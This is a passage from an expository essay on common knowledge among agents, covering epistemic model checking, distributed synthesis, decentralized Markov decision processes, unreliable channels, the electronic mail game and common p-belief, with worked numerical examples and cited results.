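*Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* (Bozianu, Dima and Enea, 2013) also restricts who sees what. It allows a circular definition to mix two agents' knowledge only if one agent observes everything the other does. If B sees everything A sees, then A confuses any two histories that B confuses. Every chain then reduces to a single step of A's relation, so common knowledge of p (C p) is equivalent to A's knowledge of p (K_A p). The same holds for any number of agents whose observations form a hierarchy. But an overseer who sees everything does not help if the two agents below it see different things.

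A check in PSPACE may still be impractical. Specifications tend to be short and systems large, so it matters how running time grows with the size of the system. For a fixed LTL formula, the growth is only linear. But Engelhardt and colleagues show that with knowledge and perfect recall, some fixed formulas are PSPACE-hard to check as the system grows, even with one agent.

### Replacing memory with a finite summary

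Real agents have limited memory. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* notes that checking agents with bounded memory reduces to checking agents without memory, by including the content of each agent's memory in the state. This can produce an enormous number of states. A language model that has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and reads 100,000 tokens at a time has about 10^500,000 possible inputs. A checking algorithm exists in principle, but it could never list that many states.

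An auditor can instead choose a small summary of what each agent has observed, such as whether it has received a certain announcement, and update it at every tick. She then runs the quick search for agents without memory, treating each agent as if it knew only its summary and its current observation. An agent that makes the same observations in two histories also has the same summary in both, so every chain between full histories corresponds to a chain in the smaller model. If the search finds no chain to a state where p is false, p is also common knowledge among agents that remember everything.

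A negative result is less informative, because the summary may omit something the agents remember. If the commander has read the plan aloud but the summary does not record this, the search will report that the plan is not common knowledge. The auditor can then add to the summary and search again, as one would strengthen an invariant that was too weak.

No method of choosing summaries can succeed every time. Suppose that for every Turing machine that never halts, some finite summary proved the claim about common knowledge in the earlier construction. An algorithm could then try every summary while also running the machine to see whether it halts. One of the two searches would always succeed, and this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So in some systems the agents always have the common knowledge in question, but no finite summary of their observations proves it.

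## Which shared goals over an infinite horizon can be certified?

A goal for agents that interact indefinitely is met by some of their possible traces and not by others. A finite part of a trace can be enough to determine whether the whole trace meets the goal, but only for some goals. An auditor with a finite description of the agents can certify more goals than one who only watches them. If nobody has written the agents' programs yet, she also has to ask whether agents who see different things have any joint strategy that meets the goal.

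### What a finite stretch of behaviour can show

Suppose two robots share a warehouse floor. "The robots never collide" is a safety goal. Any trace that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. A finite stretch of behaviour can therefore refute a safety goal but not confirm it, because the robots might collide on the next step.

"Both robots eventually finish" is a liveness goal. A finite part of the trace can confirm it, because the robots need to finish only once, but can't refute it, because they could still finish later. If orders keep arriving and the goal is that every order is eventually delivered, no finite part of the trace can confirm or refute it. The same is true of a goal about a long-run average, which doesn't depend on any finite part of the trace.

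A discounted goal gives each step a reward and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as time passes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the factor is 0.99 per step, so that no total can exceed 100:

| Goal | If the trace violates it, does a finite stretch show this? | If the trace meets it, does a finite stretch show this? |
|---|---|---|
| The robots never collide | yes | no |
| Both robots eventually finish | no | yes |
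| Every order is eventually delivered | no | no |
| The long-run average reward is at least 0.9 | no | no |
| The discounted total is at least 90 | yes | yes, if the total is above 90 |

A finite description of the system removes some of these limits. An inductive invariant can prove a safety goal, as evenness did for the counter that never reaches 7. For a liveness goal, suppose the robots' programs and the warehouse together have m states. If m steps can pass without both robots having finished, the system has visited some state twice and could repeat the same loop forever. Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle might do this if each keeps backing up to let the other pass. So if the programs guarantee that both robots eventually finish, they guarantee it within m steps. We can then replace "eventually" with a deadline, and a finite stretch can either confirm or refute "both finish within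 m steps".

This argument needs a finite number of states. It also fails if the guarantee rests on an assumption such as "a message that is sent often enough will get through", which puts no limit on how long delivery can take.

### How many steps settle a discounted goal

After n steps, all later rewards together are worth at most

0.99^n / (1 − 0.99) = 100 × 0.99^n.

To know the total to within 0.1, we need 0.99^n to be at most 0.001. This requires n to be at least ln(0.001) / ln(0.99), or about 687.3, so 688 steps are enough. A tolerance of 0.01 takes 917 steps. With a factor of 0.999, the total can reach 1,000, and a tolerance of 0.1 takes 9,206 steps.

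These numbers are small because a discounted goal gives little weight to the distant future. Two agents that earn the full reward for 1,000 steps and then stop cooperating forever lose less than 0.005 out of 100. A certificate of their discounted total is therefore almost no help to an auditor who worries that agents will abandon a shared goal late on. By contrast, a collision violates a safety goal just as much at step 10,000 as at step 10.

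The 688 steps also determine the total for only one run. If chance affects what happens, finding the expected total requires either knowing the probabilities or observing many runs.

### Finding a joint strategy

Once the robots' programs are fixed and finite, an algorithm can check whether they meet a temporal goal, whatever each robot sees. Deciding whether suitable programs exist is harder. Pnueli and Rosner (1990) study this problem, called distributed synthesis, in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*. Given a set of processors, the connections between them, and a goal in temporal logic, the task is to find a finite program for each processor so that together the programs meet the goal whatever the environment does. Whether such programs exist is decidable for one processor but undecidable for two that receive separate inputs.

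A tiling game shows why the second processor makes such a difference. The environment privately gives agent A a square on a grid, sending its row and column one binary digit at a time. It privately gives agent B the same square, the square to its right, or the square above it. When the digits end, each agent names a tile without hearing from the other. If they have the same square, they must name the same tile. If they have neighbouring squares, the tiles must be allowed to sit next to each other in that direction. An agent given the bottom left corner must name one particular tile.

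A single agent that saw both squares would only have to name two tiles that fit. When each agent sees only its own square, it needs a tile for every square it might receive, and the two sets of choices must agree everywhere. If A has the square (3, 5), B may have (4, 5). If B has (4, 5), A may also have (4, 5), and then B may have (5, 5) or (4, 6). These chains connect all the squares, so the agents can be sure of winning only if the tiles can cover the whole grid. If the environment may send any number of digits, the grid is unlimited, and no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether they can cover it.

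Two searches still settle many cases. One checks every combination of finite programs in turn, so it finds one that works if any exists. The other, for safety goals, checks whether any joint strategy keeps the agents safe for one round, then two, and so on. If no joint strategy is safe forever, it eventually reaches a number of rounds for which none is safe.

But the problem is undecidable even for safety goals. *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) notes that no algorithm can decide, for every three-agent system, whether agents 1 and 2 can keep p true forever. So for some systems, neither search ever ends. In these systems, the agents have a joint strategy that is safe forever, but every such strategy requires unlimited memory, so no finite programs can carry it out.

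### Decentralised decision problems

Planning researchers study a similar question with probabilities. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (DEC-POMDP), several agents act at each step, and the state changes with known probabilities that depend on their actions. Each agent then receives its own observation. All agents receive the same reward, so they share a goal by construction, and the only difficulty is how to pursue it.

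Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether the agents have a joint strategy that earns at least a given expected reward over a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states:

| Who acts, and what they see | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
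| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete |
| Three or more agents whose observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |

A problem is in NEXP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even when the solution is exponentially long. The proof uses a version of the tile game. If each coordinate has ten binary digits, the game takes only a few dozen steps to play, but a strategy has to assign a tile to each of 1,048,576 squares. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and solving them probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The last row shows that the difficulty can arise even when the agents together have all the information, if they cannot pool it.

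Some restricted problems are easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes that range from NEXP down to P, depending on features such as whether each agent's movements and observations are independent of the others'. They also find that letting the agents communicate doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they consider.

Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide whether any joint strategy earns at least a given amount. Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable even for one agent with partial observations, so the difficulty does not depend on agents having separate observations. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports that the single-agent problem is undecidable for both discounted totals and long-run averages. No algorithm can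 approximate the best long-run average either, even for a single agent that observes nothing.

The best discounted total can be approximated, for the same reason that 688 steps were enough to evaluate a run. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give each agent a controller, a finite set of memory nodes. Each node determines an action and, for each possible observation, the next node. In each round, their algorithm adds a node for every way of choosing an action and assigning an existing node to each observation. After t rounds, the controllers contain a joint plan that is optimal for t steps. The algorithm stops when rewards after step t could change the total by less than a chosen tolerance. Finite controllers can always come as close to the optimum as desired, though reaching it exactly may require infinitely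 many nodes.

With our numbers, the algorithm stops after 687 rounds. If an agent has two actions and two possible observations, and its controller starts with one node, adding every new node each round increases it to 3 nodes, then 21, 903, 1,631,721 and, in the fifth round, more than five trillion. The algorithm removes nodes that it can replace without loss, but Bernstein, Amato and colleagues say that it will still usually run out of resources before it reaches an optimal solution. They therefore add a faster version without the guarantee.

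### Regaining common knowledge again and again

Distributed synthesis becomes decidable if we restrict what the agents can fail to know about each other. The oldest restriction is a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything that the agents below it see. Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that, for fixed synchronous channels, the problem is decidable exactly when, in every situation, at least one of any two processors can infer what the other has observed. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (Genest, Gimbert and colleagues, 2012) lets processes exchange everything they know about the past whenever they share an action. This makes the problem decidable if the connections between processes form a tree, but the running time is a tower of exponentials as high as the tree.

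*Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) allows information to flow in any direction. It requires instead that, however the game goes, the players regain common knowledge of its current state again and again. A knowledge gap is a stretch of rounds in which they lack this common knowledge. For example, two AI systems that handle separate queues might post their full status every hour to a log that both always read. Neither knows the state of the other's queue between posts, but the whole state becomes common knowledge every hour.

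The players' memories may still differ at such a moment, but the differences no longer affect what they know about the current state or what comes next, so the game continues as if it had just started from that state. Every gap between these moments ends, and each round has only finitely many possible outcomes. A finitely branching tree with no infinite branch is finite (König's lemma), so there is a longest possible gap. The infinite game therefore divides into stretches of limited length, each with only finitely many joint plans to consider. The tile game with unlimited digits does not meet the condition, because the environment can keep sending digits forever.

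Checking whether a game meets the condition is surprisingly easy. An algorithm can decide whether the players keep regaining common knowledge of the state forever, in every possible play, using only logarithmic space, which is enough to keep track of a few positions in the game. By contrast, Berwanger and Mathew prove that no algorithm can decide whether the players ever attain it within a given part of a game.

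The check is easy because it can ignore all levels of knowledge above the first. Common knowledge of the state recurs in every play if and only if mutual knowledge of the state does, even though at a given moment the players can have mutual knowledge without common knowledge. To see why, suppose that in some play the players stop regaining common knowledge. In every later round, some chain of histories leads from the actual one to one that ends in a different state. Somewhere on the chain, a player cannot tell apart two neighbouring histories that end in different states. Histories that end in the same state can continue in the same ways, so Berwanger and Mathew can splice pieces from successive rounds into a single play where, in every round from then on, some player is unsure of the state. Mutual knowledge therefore does not recur in every play either.

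The algorithm therefore needs to follow only two states at a time, the actual one and another that some player cannot rule out. A game with m states has m^2 such pairs. The condition fails if the game can go round a loop of pairs in which the two states always differ. Otherwise, no gap lasts longer than m^2 rounds.

This also limits how many levels of knowledge matter. In a game that meets the condition, with m states and b possible observations, mutual knowledge to depth b^(m^2) is common knowledge. For ten states and two observations, this is 2^100, or about 10^30 levels, which is too many for an auditor to check one at a time.

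Deciding whether the players have a winning joint strategy is NEXPTIME-complete. The tile game with a fixed number of digits meets the condition, so the problem is at least as hard as that game. If a winning strategy exists, an algorithm can construct finite programs for it in doubly exponential time. The goal may be a safety, liveness or recurring goal, provided a finite automaton can define it from features that all the players observe.

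The condition fails if part of the state stays hidden from a player forever. For example, if the state includes whether A really pursues the shared goal G, and nothing B ever observes depends on this, the players never regain common knowledge of the state. Leaving A's goal out of the state would satisfy the condition, but any strategy the algorithm found would then depend on the assumption that A follows it.

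### Making every action public

Belardinelli and colleagues require all actions to be public. Formally, if an agent cannot tell two states apart, and the agents act differently in those states, then that agent can tell the resulting states apart. Poker and Battleships can meet this condition because everyone sees every move, even though players' cards or ships may be hidden. Auctions and systems in which agents read and write on a shared board can also meet it.

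In these systems, the initial state and the actions since then fully determine the history. Every agent has seen the actions, so two histories that an agent cannot tell apart can differ only in their initial state. If there are 50 possible initial states, a chain of such histories can never contain more than 50, however long the system has been running. In van der Meyden's example of the delayed message, by contrast, the row of histories grew by two every second. Belardinelli and colleagues can therefore use a finite automaton that reads the public actions and tracks, for each initial state, what state the system would be in now and which agents could still confuse that initial state with the others.

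The algorithm decides whether a given group of agents can enforce a temporal goal, whatever the other agents do. The goal can include claims about individual or common knowledge. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so deciding it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This is no harder than deciding the same kind of strategic claim when every agent sees everything.

The condition allows only a limited amount of private information. A shuffled deck meets the condition because the deal can be part of the initial state. Two AI assistants that keep receiving confidential requests from different users do not, because only one of them sees each request. The agents also need a common clock. Belardinelli and colleagues note that actions on social media are public but would be better modelled asynchronously, and they leave probabilities to future work.

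### Knowing one another's strategies

A designer who installs all the programs can certify that they will meet a goal together even if no agent knows what the others are running. Agents that choose their own programs need to know more. Berwanger and Mathew assume that a central planner designs the joint strategy and that the strategy is common knowledge among the players.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) makes this assumption part of the model. It uses a set of strings to describe who knows whose strategy. If the set contains "ba", B knows A's strategy. If it contains "aba", A knows that B knows A's strategy. A's strategy is common knowledge if the set contains every string of this kind that ends in "a".

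The cooperative card game Hanabi illustrates the second level. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in order of rank. Suppose A sees that B holds a 1 and that C, who plays after B, holds a 2. If A tells C about the 2 instead of telling B about the 1, B can infer that she holds a 1, and a single hint gets both cards played. This works only if B knows that A would give C this hint only when B has a 1. To choose the hint safely, A must also know that B knows this.

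Some tasks require every level of knowledge. Suppose A has 0 and B has 1. They exchange these numbers reliably and must then agree on one. A's strategy is to choose the smaller number, but A doesn't announce the choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that A's choice of 0 is common knowledge if and only if A's strategy is common knowledge. If any string is missing from the series "ba", "aba", "baba" and so on, the corresponding level of knowledge about the choice fails. Exchanging the numbers reliably doesn't help, because the agents' uncertainty is about A's program, not about any message.

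For formulas that contain only K (knowledge) and "next", an algorithm can decide whether a formula is true in a given state of such a model. If the K operators nest at most d deep, the algorithm can ignore strings longer than d + 2 letters. There is no such cut-off with C (common knowledge), because a missing string of any length can make C p false. Whether model checking is decidable for the language with K, C and "next" remains open. Adding "until" would make it undecidable, by a 1999 result of van der Meyden and Shilov. For the language without "until", Sierra Miranda and Studer suggest considering only models in which a finite set of strings and a list of the agents whose strategies are common knowledge together describe everything the agents know about one another's strategies. Common knowledge of a strategy would then be one entry in that list instead of an infinite set of strings.

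## What if communication is unreliable, and does something weaker suffice?

A certificate of common knowledge requires an event that every agent notices whenever it occurs. A message arriving over an unreliable channel is not such an event, because the sender cannot see it arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that messages that may fail to arrive never create common knowledge, however many do arrive. They also define weaker conditions that real channels can achieve, and economists have added one based on probability.

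### Removing messages one at a time

The two generals will not attack unless some message gets through, and neither may attack alone. Halpern and Moses show by induction on the number of delivered messages that under a correct protocol they never attack, even if every message arrives. The base case is the first assumption, that they do not attack if no message arrives. Now suppose that they never attack when k messages are delivered, but that on some night they attack when k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacked without knowing whether it had arrived, so he would also have attacked if it had been lost. Since the protocol is correct, the other general would have attacked too. They would then have attacked with only k messages delivered, which contradicts the assumption.

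The same method works for any fact p. Halpern and Moses assume that, at any moment, it is possible that no further message will ever arrive. They also assume that an agent that receives nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else received anything in that time either. So p is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge then had no message arrived.

The proof removes the last message to arrive. Suppose B received it. By the second assumption, there is another possible course of events in which A's record is the same but B did not receive it. If p is common knowledge, A knows that it is. What A knows depends only on its record, so p is common knowledge in the other course of events too. Repeating this step removes all the messages.

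Messages over such a channel can therefore add levels of mutual knowledge but never create common knowledge. The generals keep any common knowledge they had before they parted, such as a plan their commander read aloud to both of them. They can also gain common knowledge as time passes. For example, two agents with a shared clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

The proof does not use the first assumption, so the result also covers channels that deliver every message but have no limit on how long delivery can take.

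According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the generals have a problem because their task requires common knowledge and they cannot attain it. A designer can therefore improve the channel or relax the task.

### Deadlines, clocks and silence

A time limit on delivery does not guarantee common knowledge. In van der Meyden's example, every message arrived either immediately or a second later, yet its arrival never became common knowledge. Halpern and Moses trace such failures to uncertainty about the delay. If every message took exactly one second, A's sending a message would become common knowledge a second later. A perfect shared clock also solves the problem if the message states when A sent it, because both agents then commonly know when it must have arrived. Van der Meyden's agents had such a clock, but their message carried no timestamp.

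Common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same instant. As soon as p is common knowledge, every agent knows that it is, and an agent cannot learn this unless its record changes. Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems never achieve exact simultaneity, since there is always some uncertainty about when each processor starts and how long each message takes. They prove that agents in such a system never gain common knowledge that they lacked at the start. The same applies to people. The muddy children do not all take in their father's announcement at the same moment, so strictly speaking it never becomes common knowledge among them.

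Ben-Zvi and Moses, in *On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, assume that the agents do have a perfect clock and that each channel delivers every message within a known time limit. An agent can then learn something from not receiving a message. Suppose Alice has agreed to send Bob a message every second until she learns that p is true. If messages take at most b seconds, Bob can tell from a missing message that she has learned it. With a similar agreement, Charlie can know that Bob knows this, even though Bob and Charlie have never exchanged a message.

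Ben-Zvi and Moses also give a simple test for common knowledge of an event that nobody could have foreseen. Some agent must have received news of the event early enough for the delivery limits to guarantee that the news could reach everyone in the group by now. This condition is necessary under any protocol, and it is sufficient if every agent sends everything it knows to all its neighbours at every tick of the clock.

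For example, suppose A observes an event at tick 0. Its messages take at most 2 ticks to reach B and at most 5 to reach C. The group has common knowledge of the event by tick 5. If A's message reaches B at tick 1, and B's messages to A and C take at most 2 ticks, the group has common knowledge at tick 3. An auditor with the message log and the list of delivery limits can check this by searching finitely many agents and ticks.

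In this setting, checking a finite number of levels can also be enough. When n agents send everything they know at every tick, and d ticks have passed since the event, mutual knowledge of it to depth

(n − 1)(d − 1) + 2

implies common knowledge. For two agents after 10 ticks the depth is 11, and for five agents it is 38. Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that one level less would not be enough. The bound depends on the protocol as well as on the channel. Under another protocol, the agents can reach mutual knowledge of any chosen depth in a single round without reaching common knowledge.

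### Nearly simultaneous knowledge

Most joint tasks allow a small gap, say of ε seconds, between one agent's action and another's. Halpern and Moses therefore replace "everyone knows p" with "within some interval of ε seconds that includes the present, each agent at some point knows p", written E^ε p. Putting E^ε into the equation for common knowledge gives

X = E^ε(p and X),

and they call the greatest solution ε-common knowledge of p.

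A broadcast channel can produce ε-common knowledge if every message reaches all agents and no two arrivals are more than ε seconds apart. An agent that receives a message knows that all the others receive it within ε seconds of that moment, and that they know the same about everyone else. As soon as one agent receives the message, it is ε-common knowledge that someone sent it. The agents can then coordinate actions that they must all perform within ε seconds of one another. In some fault-tolerant protocols, for example, the working processors must all decide on the same value within a fixed time of the first decision.

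If arrival is certain but nothing limits the delay, the agents can still have eventual common knowledge. Its definition replaces the interval with "at some time". It supports tasks in which, once one agent acts, all the others must act sooner or later. The table shows whether a broadcast can give each kind of common knowledge that someone sent it:

| Kind of common knowledge | Arrivals at most ε apart | Certain arrival, unlimited delay | Messages may be lost |
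|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | only with exact timing | no | no |
| ε-common knowledge | yes | no | no |
| Eventual common knowledge | yes | yes | no |

The last column means that the generals cannot solve even an easier version of their problem. No protocol that sometimes leads them to attack can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

However, lost messages can create ε-common knowledge that something has gone wrong. Suppose two agents with perfectly synchronised clocks send each other "OK" every second, and each stops sending as soon as an expected message fails to arrive. If a message to A is lost, A stops sending, and B notices within a second. It is then ε-common knowledge that a message has failed, with ε equal to one second.

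Finite proofs work as before for ε-common knowledge and eventual common knowledge, because both obey the induction rule with their own version of "everyone knows". The designer has to prove one premise about the channel. An auditor who only watches the channel can refute the premise for ε-common knowledge by finding a message that has not reached everyone ε seconds after its first arrival, but she cannot refute the premise for eventual common knowledge in this way, since a missing message may still arrive.

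Checking levels is even less useful here than for ordinary common knowledge. If the generals exchange messages forever, and every message arrives and is acknowledged, then for every k, everyone will eventually know to depth k that A favours attacking. But this fact never becomes eventual common knowledge, because it would not have done so if no message had arrived. So even all the infinitely many levels together do not establish eventual common knowledge. They do establish ε-common knowledge of p if p stays true once it is true and the agents remember everything.

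Agents also should not rely on ε-common knowledge of a changing fact to tell whether the fact is still true. If a warning light switches off, each agent may know within the same second first that it is on and then that it is off, so "the light is on" and "the light is off" can both satisfy E^ε.

A fact p is timestamped common knowledge at T if, when each agent's own clock reads T, that agent knows p, knows that the others know p when their clocks read T, and so on. Suppose the clocks of two agents, A and B, differ by at most δ and messages take at most ε seconds. A can send B a message at t on A's clock, stating in it that it will arrive by t + ε + δ on both clocks. When an agent's clock reads t + ε + δ, that agent knows that the message was sent and that the other agent knows this at the same reading. If the clocks agree exactly, timestamped common knowledge at T is ordinary common knowledge.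 If they are within ε of each other, it implies ε-common knowledge.

This suits protocols that run in numbered phases, where "the end of phase 3" can serve as the clock reading. Agents can coordinate by phase even if they finish a phase at different times. An auditor can inspect each agent's record at the end of the phase, but she also needs a guarantee that the message always arrives in time.

### The e-mail game

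When messages may be lost, none of these conditions helps. High confidence might, since an agent that cannot be certain a message arrived can still be 99 per cent sure, but *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that this may not be enough.

The probabilities and payoffs in this example come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Two agents, A and B, each decide whether to stay with their current plan or switch to a new one. Conditions are normal with probability 0.51 and changed with probability 0.49, and only A observes which. In either case, an agent that switches alone gets −4. In normal conditions, both agents get 2 if both stay, and A's best choice is to stay. In changed conditions, both get 2 if both switch, and an agent that stays gets 0.

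If conditions have changed, A's computer automatically sends B's a message. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, and each message has a 0.01 chance of being lost. The exchange therefore ends sooner or later. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and makes its choice. Sakahara and Sato (2019), in *An Alternative Set Model of Cognitive Jump*, list the possible states by the conditions and the number of messages from A and B:

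(normal, 0, 0), (changed, 1, 0), (changed, 1, 1), (changed, 2, 1), and so on.

B cannot tell the first of these from the second, A cannot tell the second from the third, and B cannot tell the third from the fourth. They form the same line of states as before, but now with probabilities.

Suppose B has received no message. Either conditions are normal, with probability 0.51, or they have changed and A's message was lost, with probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. B is therefore about 99 per cent sure that conditions are normal and that A will stay. B's expected payoff is at least 1.98 from staying and at most −3.94 from switching, so B stays.

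Now suppose A has sent one message and received no reply. Either its message was lost, with probability 0.01, or the message arrived and the reply was lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The probability A gives to the loss of its own message is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099) = 1 / (2 − 0.01), or about 0.503.

In that case B has received nothing and stays. So A's expected payoff from switching is at most −4 × 0.503 + 2 × 0.497, or about −1.02. Staying yields 0, so A stays even though it knows conditions have changed.

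If B has received A's message and sent one confirmation, the probability that its confirmation was lost is again 0.503. In that case, A has sent only one message and stays. B therefore stays too. The same argument applies to any number of messages, so the agents never switch.

When conditions change, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost, and each adds a level of mutual knowledge. After 99 arrivals, both agents know to depth 99 that conditions have changed, yet they still act as if B had heard nothing. If the change were common knowledge, both could safely switch.

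The agents would do better with less checking. Suppose A's computer sends one message and B's never replies. A then assigns probability 0.99 to the message having arrived. If B switches whenever it receives the message, A can expect 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 from switching. B does best to switch if it receives the message and to stay otherwise. So it is an equilibrium for A to switch when conditions change and for B to switch when it receives the message, since neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Always staying is also an equilibrium. When the message arrives, both agents know that conditions have changed, but A does not know that B knows. One level of mutual knowledge can therefore support coordination in this version of the game, even though 99 levels cannot in the version with replies.

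### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines an approximation of common knowledge called common p-belief. An agent p-believes an event if it gives the event a probability of at least p. The event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

Common p-belief, like common knowledge, can be certified in one step. An event F is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone p-believes that it has. An event E is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event F has occurred that makes everyone p-believe E. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) proves this for agents that may receive uncountably many signals.

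One half of their proof is the familiar induction. When F occurs, everyone p-believes F, and therefore p-believes that everyone p-believes E, and so on. The other half shows that the event that all the levels hold is p-evident. Each level implies the ones below it, so the levels form a shrinking sequence of events. If an agent gives a probability of at least p to every event in such a sequence, it also gives at least p to all of them occurring together.

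In the game with one message and no reply, let F be the event "the message arrived". When F occurs, B is certain of it and A gives it probability 0.99, so the change in conditions is common 0.99-belief. In the game with unlimited confirmations, any event that implies the change has an earliest state on the line. In that state, one agent cannot rule out the state before it, and so gives the event a probability of at most 0.4975. So the change is not common p-belief for any p above 0.4975, however many messages arrive.

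An agent that knows conditions have changed will switch if it assigns a probability p above 2/3 to the other switching, since that makes its expected payoff, 2p − 4(1 − p), positive. The probability exceeds this threshold with a single message but does not reach it with unlimited confirmations. If switching alone lost 1 instead of 4, the threshold would be 1/3. Even with unlimited confirmations, it would then be an equilibrium for A to switch when conditions change and for B to switch once the first message arrives.

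Monderer and Samet's theorem on equilibrium generalises this. It applies to any equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are common knowledge. If the payoffs are instead very likely to be common p-belief, for some p close to 1, the agents have an approximate equilibrium in which they very probably act as they would under common knowledge. No agent can then expect to gain more than a little by changing its strategy.

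A weaker version of Aumann's theorem on agreeing to disagree also holds under common p-belief. Monderer and Samet show that if agents share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common p-belief, those probabilities differ by at most 2(1 − p). *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1993) lowers this limit to 1 − p and gives an example that reaches it. For p = 0.95, two agents' probabilities can differ by up to 0.05. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) extends common p-belief to plausibility measures, which generalise probabilities.

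To check that an event is p-evident, an auditor calculates the probability that each agent assigns to it in each state where it occurs. This is a finite calculation if there are finitely many states, but it requires the probabilities as well as the list of states. She cannot instead check one chain of beliefs at a time, such as whether A p-believes that B p-believes that A p-believes E. An event is iterated p-belief if every such chain holds. According to *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (1996), common p-belief implies iterated p-belief, but not the other way round. For any p below 1 (such as 0.999) and any r between 1/2 and p (such as 0.51), some events are almost certain to be iterated p-belief but are never common r-belief.

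Probabilities do not combine the way knowledge does. An agent that knows two things also knows both together, but an agent that assigns probability 0.9 to each of two events may assign only 0.8 to both occurring. Common p-belief requires agents to assign high probability to the combination at every level.

### Are these conditions enough in practice?

Halpern and Moses think that something weaker than common knowledge often suffices. Engineers routinely build systems that reach agreement and coordinate, although strict common knowledge is unattainable. They suggest that real generals could probably manage without attacking at exactly the same time. If messages arrive with known probabilities, a protocol can ensure that when one general attacks, the other very probably does too.

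Halpern and Moses also explain when agents can safely act as if they had common knowledge. Suppose A treats a message as common knowledge once A sends it, and B does so once B receives it. Until the message arrives, A may be wrong about what B knows. Halpern and Moses call such beliefs internally consistent if no agent ever receives information that conflicts with them. A designer can prove this by finding a set of ideal runs in which the beliefs are true and showing that every record an agent could have in a real run also occurs in one of the ideal runs. A protocol in phases passes this test if no message ever arrives in the wrong phase.

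This shows only that the agents will not notice their mistakes. The sites of a distributed database may record a transaction at slightly different times, so their histories briefly differ. An outsider who reads two sites during that interval could exploit the difference, even if neither site ever detects it.

Many tasks also need only a fixed number of levels. With k muddy children, depth k is enough, and a hint in Hanabi may need only two. An agent's best action in these tasks does not depend on what happens further along the chain, but in the e-mail game it does, no matter how far along. Staying is right for B when it has heard nothing, so it is right for A after one message, and so on without end. A designer who wants to rely on a finite depth therefore has to show that this kind of dependence stops at some point.

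It is also unclear how far the e-mail game's conclusion applies to ordinary communication. *Faulty Communication* finds that the conclusion still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and in groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold when the players choose whether to communicate. Sakahara and Sato object that after a huge number of replies, people do not usually doubt that a fact is common knowledge. They propose a different theory of infinity, in which very long chains of states no longer count as connected. This may describe how people think about long exchanges, but it does not change the probabilities. After a thousand replies, an agent that waits in vain for the next one must still assign a probability of 0.503 to its own last message having been lost.

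Common p-belief can also be fragile when every agent's information is very accurate, because a small measurement error can remove it completely. Kajii and Morris describe two agents that each observe a number on a circular scale from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are the same point. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere within a small distance of the other. Let that distance be 0.001, and let E be "at least one of the numbers is more than 0.01 away from 0". If both numbers are close to 0.5, both agents are certain of E. But for p = 0.9, each further level of belief requires the numbers to be at least 0.0008 further from 0. By level 625 at the latest, no numbers meet the requirement, so E is never common 0.9-belief. If the two numbers were always identical, E would be common p-belief for every p whenever it was true.

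Small chances of failure accumulate when agents interact indefinitely. If A sends B one message per round and each has an independent 0.99 chance of arriving, the chance that the first 100 all arrive is about 0.37, and the chance that none is ever lost is zero. Common 0.99-belief about each round can support coordination in that round, but not a safety goal that a single failure would violate.

Sending more copies over time can solve this if losses are independent. Suppose A sends enough copies in round n that the chance of losing them all is at most 0.01/2^n. This takes 2 copies in round 1 and 17 in round 100. The chances of failure then add up to at most 0.01 over all rounds. Let F be "at least one copy arrives in every round, forever". A receives no replies and always gives F a probability of at least 0.99. If F is true, B has received a copy in every round so far and also gives F a probability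 of at least 0.99. So F is 0.99-evident at all times, and a short finite proof establishes common 0.99-belief about infinitely many future rounds. The proof doesn't apply if losses are correlated, as when someone cuts the cable and all the copies are lost together.

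## Can agents that read one another's code settle their expectations finitely?

Software agents, unlike generals on two hills, can learn about each other by reading each other's source code. If A has B's code, A needs no messages to find out what B will do. But B may be reading A's code at the same time, and B's action may depend on what it finds there.

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so ordinary game theory predicts that both defect.

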